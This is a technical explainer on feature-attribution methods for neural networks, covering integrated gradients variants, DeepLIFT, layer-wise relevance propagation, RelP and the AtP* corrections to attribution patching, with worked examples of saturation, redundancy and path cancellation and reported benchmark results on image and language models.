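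A stretch of the path where the output is flat can still produce large scores, because the output may change in other directions. Suppose we add 5 × x3 − 5 × x4 to the two-input example and set all four inputs to 1. The two new terms cancel at every point on the path, so the output still climbs to 1 by the halfway mark and stays there. If we split the path where the output reaches 90% of its rise, the later part gives x1 and x2 scores of 0.05 each, and gives x3 and x4 scores of 2.75 and −2.75. The absolute values of these scores sum to 5.6, compared with 5.4 for the earlier part.

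The large later scores in this example reflect real effects, because x3 and x4 have single effects of 5 and −5. Large scores from a flat stretch could thus be noise or genuine effects that offset one another. Miglani and colleagues' other results suggest that they are noise in the image classifiers. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical patterns of scores and near 0 for unrelated ones. For Inception-v3, the similarity between the earlier and later scores was only 0.26, and the complete scores resembled the later part (0.88) more than the earlier part (0.63).

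Their remedy, Split IG, keeps only the part of the path before the split. To compare the versions, they removed pixels in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves of model output. A larger gap indicates a better ranking.

| Network | Before the split | After the split | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
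| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

Split IG's attributions also changed less when small random noise was added to the image. Its gains over using the whole path are consistent but moderate, and attributions from the later part of the path still rank pixels with some success. In the two-input example, Split IG leaves the shares equal, at 0.45 each. But because it drops the later part, it gives no credit to a redundant cause that would begin to contribute only after the output has levelled off.

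These measurements used the scores before the final softmax. When the network is nearly certain of its answer, softmax shrinks the gradients from the flat stretch, which can hide the problem without solving it. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting both the output and the gradients along the path before trusting the total.

### A path that adapts to the network

Instead of cutting the path short, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, change its route. They also found that gradients could stay large while the output hardly changed, and that errors accumulated because the gradients at neighbouring points tended to agree. Guided IG tries to move each pixel while its slope is small, so that irrelevant pixels gather little credit. It works as follows:

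1. Start at the reference input and calculate the slope for every pixel that has not yet reached its final value.
2. Select the pixels with the smallest slopes, ignoring sign. The implementation takes the lowest 10%.
3. Move only those pixels some way towards their final values, and add the resulting changes to their scores.
4. Recalculate the slopes and repeat until the image is complete.

Guided IG's scores still satisfy completeness, because they come from a path between the same two endpoints. When the slopes are exactly tied, the formal rule moves the inputs together, so the two-input example at (1, 1) still gives 1/2 and 1/2. But a tiny difference in slope can give one input all the credit. For min(1, x1 + 1.01 × x2), the slopes at the start are 1 and 1.01, so x1, the slightly weaker input, moves first. It brings the output to 1 by itself and gets all the credit, and x2 gets none. Guided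 IG can produce this all-or-nothing division because it chooses an order for the inputs, whereas the straight path of ordinary integrated gradients avoids it and gives about 0.498 and 0.502.

Kapishnikov and colleagues also propose a version with anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the straight line that the path must pass through. They added anchors to keep the path from straying into unfamiliar images, but anchors also divide credit more evenly between redundant inputs, because neither input can reach its final value long before the other. With 20 anchors, the two inputs in the example above receive 0.52 and 0.48.

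The reported results measure how well high scores pick out the regions that people marked in the images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | ImageNet photographs (Inception) | Retina scans |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.863 |

The free path did best of the three on photographs. On the retina scans it did worse than a simple edge detector, which scored 0.643, and it needed anchors to be competitive. Agreement with human markings is also weak evidence about redundancy, because a method could score well by finding one sufficient part of a bird and ignoring another from which the network could have recognised the bird just as easily.

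### Choosing the number of steps

For a real network, software approximates the integral by calculating slopes at evenly spaced points and averaging them. Using too few points can bring back the failure the method was meant to fix. Sarpong and Commey illustrate saturation with f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 and a reference of 0. The output changes by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. If the slope is calculated only at the actual input, integrated gradients reduce to the gradient estimate and return 0.034.

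Sundararajan and colleagues' formula samples the slope at the end of each interval. For this function, it gives 0.77 with 10 steps, 0.87 with 20 and 0.94 with 50. Sampling at the middle of each interval is much more accurate on this smooth curve, giving 0.991 with 20 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. They advise users to check whether the scores add up to the change in output, and to take more steps if they don't.

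This check matters more when inputs are redundant. If each of 1,000 inputs suffices on its own, the slopes are nonzero only in the first thousandth of the path. The standard formula with 300 steps would miss that stretch and give every input a score of zero. The scores would total 0 even though the output had changed by 1, which would reveal the error. But the check can't detect a poor division of credit, because every path between the same endpoints gives the same total.

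### Choosing the reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, vectors of zeros in place of the words. A near-zero output isn't enough. For example, one can alter a picture of a microscope imperceptibly so that the network's score for "elephant" falls to zero, but with that picture as the reference, the attributions would reflect the altered microscope as well as the elephant.

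A black reference has a drawback too. The formula multiplies each average slope by the distance xᵢ − rᵢ, so a black pixel receives zero credit even if the network relies on that pixel being black. Sarpong and Commey think a blurred or average image usually suits photographs better. In Kapishnikov and colleagues' experiments, no reference was best in every case. Averaging over two random references raised the score of ordinary integrated gradients from 0.655 to 0.689 on the photographs but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on the retina scans.

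The reference must turn off all the redundant causes, because a reference that already produces the full output leaves no credit to divide. A reference that turns them off only partly leaves less credit. In the two-input example, a reference of (0, 0.5) starts the output at 0.5. The first input then receives a credit of 1/3 and the second 1/6, which add up to the remaining rise of 1/2.

Expected gradients, a variant that averages over references from the training data, can therefore give redundant causes less credit. Suppose each input is equally often 0 or 1 in the data, independently of the other. Only one reference in four has both inputs at 0, and the other three already produce the full output. At (1, 1), each input receives an average score of 1/8, a quarter of what it gets from the all-zero reference.

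## How does DeepLIFT assign credit where the gradient is zero?

Integrated gradients need the slope at many points between the reference input and the actual one, whereas DeepLIFT needs only the two endpoints. It runs the network on both inputs, records the value of every unit in each run, and uses the differences to pass credit backwards from the output. A unit whose slope is zero can still have different values in the two runs, so credit can pass through it.

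### Differences in place of slopes

For any unit x, let Δx be its present value minus its reference value. DeepLIFT gives each input x of a unit t a contribution C(x, t) and requires these contributions to sum to Δt, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. Across a whole network, this requirement amounts to completeness.

Dividing a contribution by the change that produced it gives a multiplier:

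m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

A multiplier is like a slope, except that it covers the whole distance from the reference value instead of a tiny step. Multipliers also combine as slopes do. If x affects z through several units y, then:

m(x, z) = Σ m(x, y) × m(y, z), summed over every y

This chain rule allows a single backward pass to score every input. The inputs' contributions to z still add up to Δz, because the contributions to each y add up to Δy, each y contributes Δy × m(y, z) to z, and these amounts add up to Δz.

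Each step in the network then needs its own multiplier. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. A nonlinearity such as ReLU has only one input, which must account for the whole change, so the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input. This is the Rescale rule. If the change in input is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

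The network for the two-input example computes h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and then y = 1 − h.

| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The input to the ReLU falls by 2 and its output falls by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2. The other two steps each have a weight of −1, so the multiplier from x1 to y is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Since x1 changed by 1, it receives 1/2, and so does x2. The gradient calculation is the same except that it uses the ReLU's current slope of 0 instead of 1/2.

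When Suzy throws alone and twice as hard as she needs to, at (2, 0), the ReLU's multiplier is again 1/2. Her throw receives a credit of 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is its true single effect.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores. The two methods agree whenever the network is a single nonlinearity applied to a weighted sum, because the Rescale multiplier is then exactly the average slope along the straight path. DeepLIFT therefore has the same weakness of dividing credit according to input size. At (2, 1) it gives 2/3 and 1/3, and n equal redundant inputs receive 1/n each.

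With more layers, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can give different results, and DeepLIFT's are sometimes better. For min(1, 2 × x1 + ReLU(2 × x2 − 1)) at (1, 1), integrated gradients give x2 no credit, because x1 brings the output to its cap before x2 begins to contribute. DeepLIFT compares only the start and end points, between which x1 adds 2 to the sum and x2 adds 1. It therefore assigns 2/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2, so the redundant cause, x2, gets some credit.

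### Inputs that push in opposite directions

Rescale can still give a real cause no credit. For example, a network can compute min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (2, 1) with a zero reference, the input and output of the ReLU both rise from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. Through the ReLU, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes −1. Subtracting these from x1's direct contribution of 2 leaves x1 with 0 and x2 with 1, even though both inputs are necessary for the output.

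The calculation overlooks that x2 can lower the ReLU's output only because x1 has raised it. Shrikumar and colleagues deal with this through a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the positive and negative changes to a unit's input. It measures the effect of each in both possible orders and takes the average:

1. If the positive change of 2 comes first, the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2. The negative change of −1 then lowers it to 1.
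2. If the negative change comes first, the output stays at 0. The positive change then raises it to 1.
3. On average, the positive change contributes (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 and the negative change contributes (−1 + 0) / 2 = −0.5.

After the final subtraction, x1 receives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and x2 receives 0.5.

RevealCancel also helps with redundant causes. For max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 at (1, 0.9), Rescale gives x1 all the credit, although x2 alone would produce an output of 0.9. RevealCancel assigns 0.55 to x1 and 0.45 to x2, which are the Shapley values. At (1, 1), each input receives 1/2.

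RevealCancel computes Shapley values for the positive and negative changes at one unit. It doesn't separate inputs that change the unit's input in the same direction, so it leaves the scores in the two-input example unchanged. It can also credit inputs to a unit that never becomes active. For instance, ReLU(x1 − x2 − 5) is 0 at both (0, 0) and (6, 6), but RevealCancel gives x1 a score of 1/2 and x2 a score of −1/2. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale where activity below a unit's threshold is probably noise.

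Another choice is where to begin the backward pass. In *Not Just A Black Box*, which describes an earlier version of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) apply the logistic function to x1 + x2. With x1 at 100 and x2 at 0, x1 receives 0.5. When both inputs are at 100, each receives 0.25. They recommend scoring x1 + x2 instead, so that an input at 100 receives 100 regardless of the other. This prevents the dilution, but the scores then explain the sum, to which each input adds separately, rather than the logistic output. It also doesn't help with plateaus deeper in the network.

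### The 2017 experiments

Shrikumar and colleagues first tested DeepLIFT on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image. Each method chose the pixels that most favoured the original digit over the target. Across 1,000 images, erasing the pixels chosen by DeepLIFT with RevealCancel shifted the network's prediction towards the target more than erasing those chosen by the other backpropagation methods.

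Saturation probably had little to do with this result. Integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient times input, so Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation was uncommon on these images. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale made DeepLIFT worse, so the advantage seems to come from RevealCancel's separate treatment of positive and negative changes.

The other experiment used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters containing up to three copies of each of two short patterns, named GATA1 and TAL1 after the proteins that bind to them. A network learned to detect each pattern and the two together. For the joint task, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave TAL1 a score of zero or less even for a strong match. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

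Detecting both patterns together resembles taking a min, because each pattern is necessary, so the experiment mainly tested joint requirements. Some sequences also contained several copies of TAL1, which is a case of redundancy. RevealCancel spread the credit across the copies, so each scored lower than a single copy would have.

### Why equivalent networks can receive different scores

Ancona and colleagues show that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation with one substitution. At each nonlinearity f, with present input z and reference input z⁰, it replaces the slope with:

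[f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰)

This is the nonlinearity's average slope between the two values. Multiplying these averages across layers does not always give the average slope of the whole network, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. In their tests, DeepLIFT was still usually close to integrated gradients, especially for simple models.

The scores therefore depend on the steps a network uses to compute its output. Suppose a second network computes min(1, min(1, x1) + x2), which caps x1 before adding x2. For non-negative inputs, its output equals min(1, x1 + x2). But at (2, 1) the first cap reduces x1's change from 2 to 1, and the second cap halves both contributions. Rescale then gives 1/2 and 1/2, compared with 2/3 and 1/3 in the original network.

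The scores differ only because the second network has an extra cap, which never changes the output for non-negative inputs. Scores that reflect a network's structure might be useful in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the effect and another is only a backup, but neither input is a backup in either of these networks.

Ancona and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT also loses completeness if a network multiplies units together and the method uses ordinary slopes at the multiplication. If two factors each rise from 0 to 1, each receives the full output of 1, so the scores add up to 2 instead of 1. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT has a rule that gives each factor half, restoring the total. Language models multiply units constantly, so the choice of rule matters for them.

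### Relevance propagation and attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, 2015) also passes credit backwards, but it starts from the output's actual value and uses no reference run. It divides each unit's credit, called relevance, among the unit's inputs in proportion to how much each adds to the unit's value. Ancona and colleagues show that the basic rule replaces each nonlinearity's slope with f(z) / z. For ReLU, this ratio equals the ordinary slope, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. In the two-input example, LRP therefore gives both inputs zero relevance and assigns all of it to the constant 1 in y = 1 − h.

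Applying LRP to a language model also requires a rule for attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. An attention layer computes a score for each position, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up a "value" from each position in proportion to its weight. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats the weights as constants, so relevance passes through the values but not the scores.

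Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this avoids the softmax without explaining it. Their method divides the relevance equally between the weights and the values, and then passes the weights' share back to the scores:

relevance of score i = score i × (Rᵢ − weight i × ΣR)

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of weight i, and ΣR is the total over all the weights. The rule doesn't assign all of the relevance to the scores. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by noting that a softmax produces equal positive weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. But the rule is equivalent to gradient times input at the softmax, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, so it brings back the saturation problem.

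In an example attention layer with two positions, the scores are 10 and 0 and the values are 1 and 0. The first position's weight and the output are both nearly 1. The table shows the credit for the first position's value and score, with 0 as the reference for each.

| Method | Value | Attention score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact single effect | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0.0005 |
| LRP with constant weights | 1 | 0 |
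| AttnLRP | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Rescale with the 2016 product rule | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Setting the first score to 0 would make the weights equal and halve the output, but the softmax is so flat at 10 that gradient times input and AttnLRP both give that score almost no credit. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does give it credit, because it uses differences from the reference. Rescale applies here only because a softmax over two positions depends only on the difference between their scores. A softmax over more positions would need another rule.

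Attention scores determine how much the model draws from each position. Treating the attention weights as constants avoids the errors of the softmax rule, but it assigns zero credit to any component that affects the output only through these scores, however important that component is.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests this trade-off on BERT, an older language model, here trained to classify film reviews. The paper compares each word's score with the exact effect of masking that word. It also applies Miglani and colleagues' pixel-removal test to words. A larger gap in that test indicates a better ranking.

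| Method | Correlation with single effects: SST | IMDB | Removal gap: SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact single effects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| LRP with constant weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, a collection of short texts, constant weights brought the scores much closer to the single effects. Most of the improvement came from BERT's middle and later layers. On the longer IMDB reviews, the improvement almost disappeared.

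The removal results for IMDB are more relevant to redundancy. Both forms of LRP ranked words about twice as well as the exact single effects did. A long review may express the same opinion several times, so removing many words matters even though no single word matters much. You et al. suggest only that longer texts contain more correlated features, and they didn't test whether particular words were redundant. But the result shows that a method can agree poorly with single effects and still be better at finding words that matter together.

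AttnLRP's equal division of products also makes its scores depend on the order of multiplication. You et al. illustrate this with x1 × x2 × x3 at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. Multiplying x1 and x2 first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying x2 and x3 first gives 12, 6 and 6. Each input's single effect is 24 in both cases. In two attention networks without a softmax that differed only in this order, the AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79.

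### Relevance in place of gradients: RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use relevance rules to improve attribution patching. They replace its gradient with a coefficient from LRP, calculated on the original, unpatched run:

RelP score = (patched value − original value) × LRP coefficient

This requires two forward passes and one backward pass, as attribution patching does.

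One of RelP's rules concerns normalisation layers, which rescale a set of activations to a standard size. Doubling all the activations barely changes the result, so the slope in that direction is close to zero and gradient times input sums to almost zero. This is a form of saturation, since setting all the activations to zero would remove the signal. RelP treats the scaling factor as a constant, so the activations can receive credit. It also lists the option of treating attention weights as constants, but the experiments didn't use it, so the ordinary gradient still applied at the softmax.

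Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on a task in which a model must complete a sentence with the right name. They used 100 pairs of prompts with the names swapped, and measured how closely each method's scores correlated with activation patching results. The table shows four of the eight models. Each cell lists the correlation for attribution patching first, then for RelP. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and the MLPs are the layers between attention layers.

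| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons across the eight models, all except the one for attention outputs in GPT-2 small. The improvement was usually smallest for attention outputs. Qwen2-7B, the largest model, had the lowest RelP correlations, so the near-perfect results from GPT-2 may not hold for larger models.

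They also used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. These circuits preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten integration steps. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later compared circuit-finding methods and found that AttnLRP also came close to integrated gradients on most tasks when scoring attention heads and MLPs.

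The correlations show that RelP approximates single effects well on this task, but not that it finds redundant causes, whose single effects are near zero. RelP also doesn't correct every flat slope. At (2, 0) in the two-input example, with (0, 0) as the patch, the ReLU is inactive in the original run, so its coefficient is 0. RelP therefore gives x1 a score of 0, although x1's single effect is 1. The models in the experiments use smoother functions than ReLU, but they have nearly the same problem. For GELU, the function in GPT-2, the coefficient at an input of −4 is about 0.00003. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because its multipliers use the unit's values from both runs.

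## Why does attribution patching miss causes in attention layers, and what does AtP* change?

DeepLIFT and RelP change the rules for passing credit back through a network. AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the ordinary gradient almost everywhere and corrects attribution patching at two points where it tends to miss components with real effects: the softmax in attention layers and the sum of a component's effects along different paths.

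### The formula and its cost

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2022), starts from the idea that swapping one activation is usually a small change to a large model, so a straight-line estimate of its effect should often be close. For noising, the estimate is:

estimated change in output = (corrupted value − clean value) × (slope of the output with respect to the component, in the clean run)

An activation usually consists of many numbers, so attribution patching multiplies each difference by its own slope and adds the products. Apart from its sign, this sum is the gradient estimate from the two-input example, with the corrupted run supplying the reference value. Nanda mostly discusses denoising, which swaps the clean and corrupted runs in the formula.

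Scoring every component takes three passes through the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save those too.
3. Run a backward pass from the clean output, which gives the slope with respect to every saved activation.

After that, each score needs only subtraction, multiplication and addition, so the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of components. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), Nanda estimates that scoring every attention head at every position this way is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching. The speedup is greater for smaller components, since there are more of them. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

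Nanda recommends the method as a filter. The researcher ranks the components by their estimates and then patches the highest-ranked ones exactly. The exact patch corrects an estimate that is too high and takes one extra run, but the researcher never patches a component whose estimate is far too low, so that error goes unnoticed. False negatives, components with real effects but tiny estimates, are therefore the more serious error.

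In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were close to the exact results for attention head outputs and most layers. They were poor for the first MLP layer and the residual stream, where a patch replaces much of the signal at once. Nanda also expected the method to fail in circuits that rely on a few attention weights very close to 0 or 1.

### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a query at the position that will receive information and a key at each position that could supply it. It multiplies the query by each key to get scores, which the softmax turns into attention weights.

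If there are only two positions and the first key's score is 8 higher than the second's, the first position's weight is 1 / (1 + e^(−8)), or 0.9997. Replacing the first key with its corrupted value makes the two scores equal, and the weight drops to 0.5.

The slope of a weight w with respect to its own score is w × (1 − w). At w = 0.9997, the slope is about 0.000335. Multiplying it by the 8-point drop in the score gives a predicted drop in the weight of 0.0027. The weight actually drops by 0.4997, about 186 times as much.

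The same calculation for other changes in the lead shows when the gradient goes wrong:

| Lead of the first score | Actual change in its weight | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From 8 to 0 | −0.4997 | −0.0027 |
| From −8 to 0 | +0.4997 | +0.0027 |
| From 0 to 8 | +0.4997 | +2 |
| From 16 to 8 | −0.0003 | −0.000001 |
| From 1 to 0 | −0.23 | −0.20 |

In the second row, the head almost ignores a position in the clean run but would use it heavily after the patch. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only once its score changes by about log(1/α). Here α is 0.000335 and log(1/α) is 8, which is the change the patch makes, but the slope at the starting point barely reflects the resulting increase in weight.

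The gradient estimate in the third row is impossibly large, since a weight cannot rise by 2. An exact patch would reveal this error. In the fourth row, the weight is even closer to 1 than in the first, but the near-zero estimate is about right because the patch hardly changes the weight. A saturated weight therefore causes a false negative only when the patch moves it out of the flat region, as in the first two rows.

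Nothing in the first row is redundant, just as when Suzy throws alone and twice as hard as she needs to. The exact single effect would credit the key.

Values don't have this problem at the softmax, because the head's output changes in proportion to each value if the attention weights stay fixed. Neurons in MLP layers could have it, since they also apply functions with flat regions. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by patching each neuron's output instead of its input. Both patches have the same exact effect, but the linear approximation for the output doesn't have to cover the neuron's own nonlinearity.

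### Recomputing the softmax

Attribution patching uses a linear estimate for everything that happens after the patched component. For a query or a key, the first step is the softmax, which takes little compute to calculate exactly. AtP* calculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

For a query, the correction works as follows:

1. Take the query from the corrupted run and the keys from the clean run.
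2. Multiply them to get new attention scores, and apply the softmax to get new weights.
3. Subtract the clean weights from the new ones.
4. Multiply each difference by the slope of the model's output with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

In symbols, the corrected score is:

corrected estimate = Σ (patched weight − clean weight) × (slope of the output with respect to that weight), summed over positions

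In the example with two positions, suppose the first position's value adds 1 to the model's output for each unit of weight and the second adds nothing, so the slopes with respect to the weights are 1 and 0. Patching changes the first weight by −0.4997 and the second by +0.4997, so the corrected estimate is −0.4997 × 1 + 0.4997 × 0 = −0.4997. This is the exact effect, whereas ordinary attribution patching would give −0.0027. The example patches a key, but with a single query the arithmetic is the same.

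Correcting for a key takes more work in a longer text, because the key affects the attention weights for the query at its own position and every later query. The correction finds the change in weights for each of those queries, multiplies the changes by the slopes, and adds the products. Doing this separately for every key in a text of T tokens would take on the order of T³ operations per head.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T² by using a property of the softmax. When one score changes, the other weights keep the same proportions among themselves, so the method only has to compute the patched key's new weight and rescale the rest. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a patch lowers the first score by about 1.1. This divides the first weight's odds by 3, from 1.5 (0.6/0.4) to 0.5, so its new weight is 1/3. The other two share the remaining 2/3 in their old ratio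 of three to one, which gives 1/2 and 1/6. With 1,024 tokens, the shortcut replaces about a billion operations with about a million.

For all queries and keys together, the correction costs less than two extra forward passes.

Like DeepLIFT, AtP*'s query and key correction uses the whole change in the softmax's output instead of its slope. Unlike DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, it works for a softmax over any number of positions. But it changes one query or key at a time and leaves all the others at their clean values, so it improves the estimate of a single effect, while DeepLIFT divides up a joint effect.

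AtP* still relies on the gradient for the steps after the attention weights. Suppose a later layer caps the head's output at 0.8. In the clean run the output is 0.9997, above the cap, so the slope with respect to the first weight is 0, and so is the corrected estimate. But patching the key would lower the capped output from 0.8 to 0.5. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of attribution patching's error comes from such later steps.

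### Cancellation between paths

The second kind of false negative can occur even when no slope is flat. A component in a language model can affect the final prediction directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Its total effect is the sum of the two.

Suppose a component has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a true total effect of 0.10. Attribution patching estimates the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99. The estimated total is then 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01. The 10% error on one path becomes a 90% error in the total, and the component may fall thousands of places in a ranking of millions.

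Cancellation also makes the total effect easy to overestimate. If the method understated the indirect effect by a tenth, at −0.81, the estimated total would be 0.19. This error would be harmless because the component would rank higher than it should, whereas an underestimate of the total would stay hidden.

Recomputing the softmax cannot fix this in general, because the small error may come from any nonlinearity along the indirect path. Each slope may be reasonably accurate on its own.

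### GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues' answer is GradDrop, which deliberately leaves out part of the network in the backward pass so that the two effects can't cancel. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, as if that layer would keep its clean output whatever happened earlier. This removes every path that runs through the layer. GradDrop then combines the results:

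GradDrop score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ |estimate with one layer dropped|, summed over all L layers

Taking absolute values keeps the estimates from cancelling in the sum. Dividing by L − 1 is the same as averaging the L estimates and scaling by L / (L − 1). The scaling is necessary because dropping the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero. Without the scaling, a component with only a direct effect would get too low a score.

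Suppose the component with effects of +1.00 and −0.90 is in the first layer of a four-layer model, and its whole indirect effect runs through layer 3.

| Layer dropped | Paths that remain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 |
| 2 | Direct and indirect | 0.01 |
| 3 | Direct only | 1.00 |
| 4 | Direct and indirect | 0.01 |

The average is 1.02 / 4 = 0.255, and multiplying by 4/3 gives a score of 0.34. Plain attribution patching gave 0.01, so the component moves far up the ranking and is much more likely to reach the exact check.

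The new score is also 3.4 times the true total effect of 0.10, so it is not a more accurate estimate of that effect. Perfect slopes would not fix this, because even with an exact indirect effect of −0.90, the four estimates would be 0, 0.10, 1.00 and 0.10, and the score would be 0.40. GradDrop mixes the total effect with the effects the component would have if parts of the network did not respond to it.

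This can also put components in the wrong order. A component whose only effect is a direct effect of 0.20 gets a GradDrop score of 0.20 and ranks below the component with a score of 0.34, although its true effect is twice as large as the other's. This matters little for a search as long as both rank near the top, because the exact patches will then put them in the right order.

The size of the boost depends on the network's depth. In a 36-layer model with the same effects, one of the 35 informative estimates would be 1.00 and the other 34 would be 0.01, so the score would be about 0.04. That is still four times the plain estimate but now below the true effect.

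GradDrop can give a positive score even when effects cancel exactly and the total effect is zero. In the example of the hiker who ducks under a boulder, dropping the layer that computes the ducking leaves only the boulder's direct effect, so the boulder gets credit for an outcome that doesn't depend on it. Kramár and colleagues think scores more than about three times the plain estimate will be uncommon, because they require a lot of cancellation between paths.

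GradDrop cannot fix saturation. If the slope is zero along every path, removing some of the paths still leaves it at zero. Both inputs in the two-input example would still get zero attribution at (1, 1), and so would Suzy's lone throw at (2, 0).

GradDrop adds L backward passes, though reusing intermediate results can cut that number by about half. It is easy to combine with the query and key correction, because only the slopes with respect to the attention weights change between passes. AtP* combines the two. For scoring connections between components, Kramár and colleagues recommend leaving GradDrop out, because the cancelling paths already show up as separate connections.

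### Tests on the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In some tests, the components were individual MLP neurons at each position in the text, and in others they were the queries, keys, values and outputs of each attention head. The output measure was the loss, the negative log probability of the correct next word.

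Most tests used a single pair of prompts, because finding the true effects requires an exact patch for every component. In one pair, the model had to name a country, with Barcelona and Spain in the clean prompt and Beijing and China in the corrupted one. In another, the clean prompt said that Michael and Jessica went to a bar and Michael gave a drink to someone, so the model should answer "Jessica". In the corrupted prompt, Ashley gave the drink. A third pair came from two unrelated passages of ordinary text, which differ in many ways. The tests also used two larger sets, one of 120 pairs like the one about the bar and one of 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

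The AtP* paper compares the methods by their "cost of verified recall", the number of forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. A method first ranks the components, and the researcher then patches them in that order until all K have turned up. The count includes the passes used for the ranking. If the ranking were perfect and required no passes to compute, the total would be K.

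False negatives greatly worsen a method's score on this measure. If a method ranks nine of the ten most important components in the first nine places and the tenth in place 5,000, finding the first nine takes nine exact patches, but finding all ten takes 5,000.

Plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any of the alternatives tested, which included patching in random order, patching fixed blocks of components, and patching random subsets. AtP* improved on it. When only 90% of the top components had to be found, the remaining misses mattered much less, so even for AtP*, the errors that added the most compute involved a small minority of components. The methods did only somewhat worse on the two unrelated passages, where the patches disturb much more than one fact.

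A plot of each attention component's true rank against its estimated rank, for Pythia-12B on the country prompts, shows where the improvement came from. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these changed an attention weight by a large amount, as expected if saturation caused the errors. The query and key correction moved most of the underranked queries and keys close to their true ranks, and GradDrop added a smaller improvement.

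MLP neurons have no softmax to recompute, so the improvement there came from GradDrop, which greatly raised the ranks of the worst false negatives. To check that cancellation had caused these misses, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The component in the four-layer example would have a ratio of 1.00 / 0.10 = 10. The three neurons that GradDrop most clearly recovered had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77.

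The first two ratios fit the explanation well. If the direct effect is 5.35 times the total, other paths cancelled at least four-fifths of it, and at 12.2 times they cancelled more than nine-tenths. The ratio of 0 doesn't support the explanation, because that neuron had no direct effect and any cancellation must have occurred between indirect paths, which the ratio doesn't measure. Only two of these neurons therefore show clear evidence of cancellation, though GradDrop's improvement in the ranking doesn't depend on that diagnosis.

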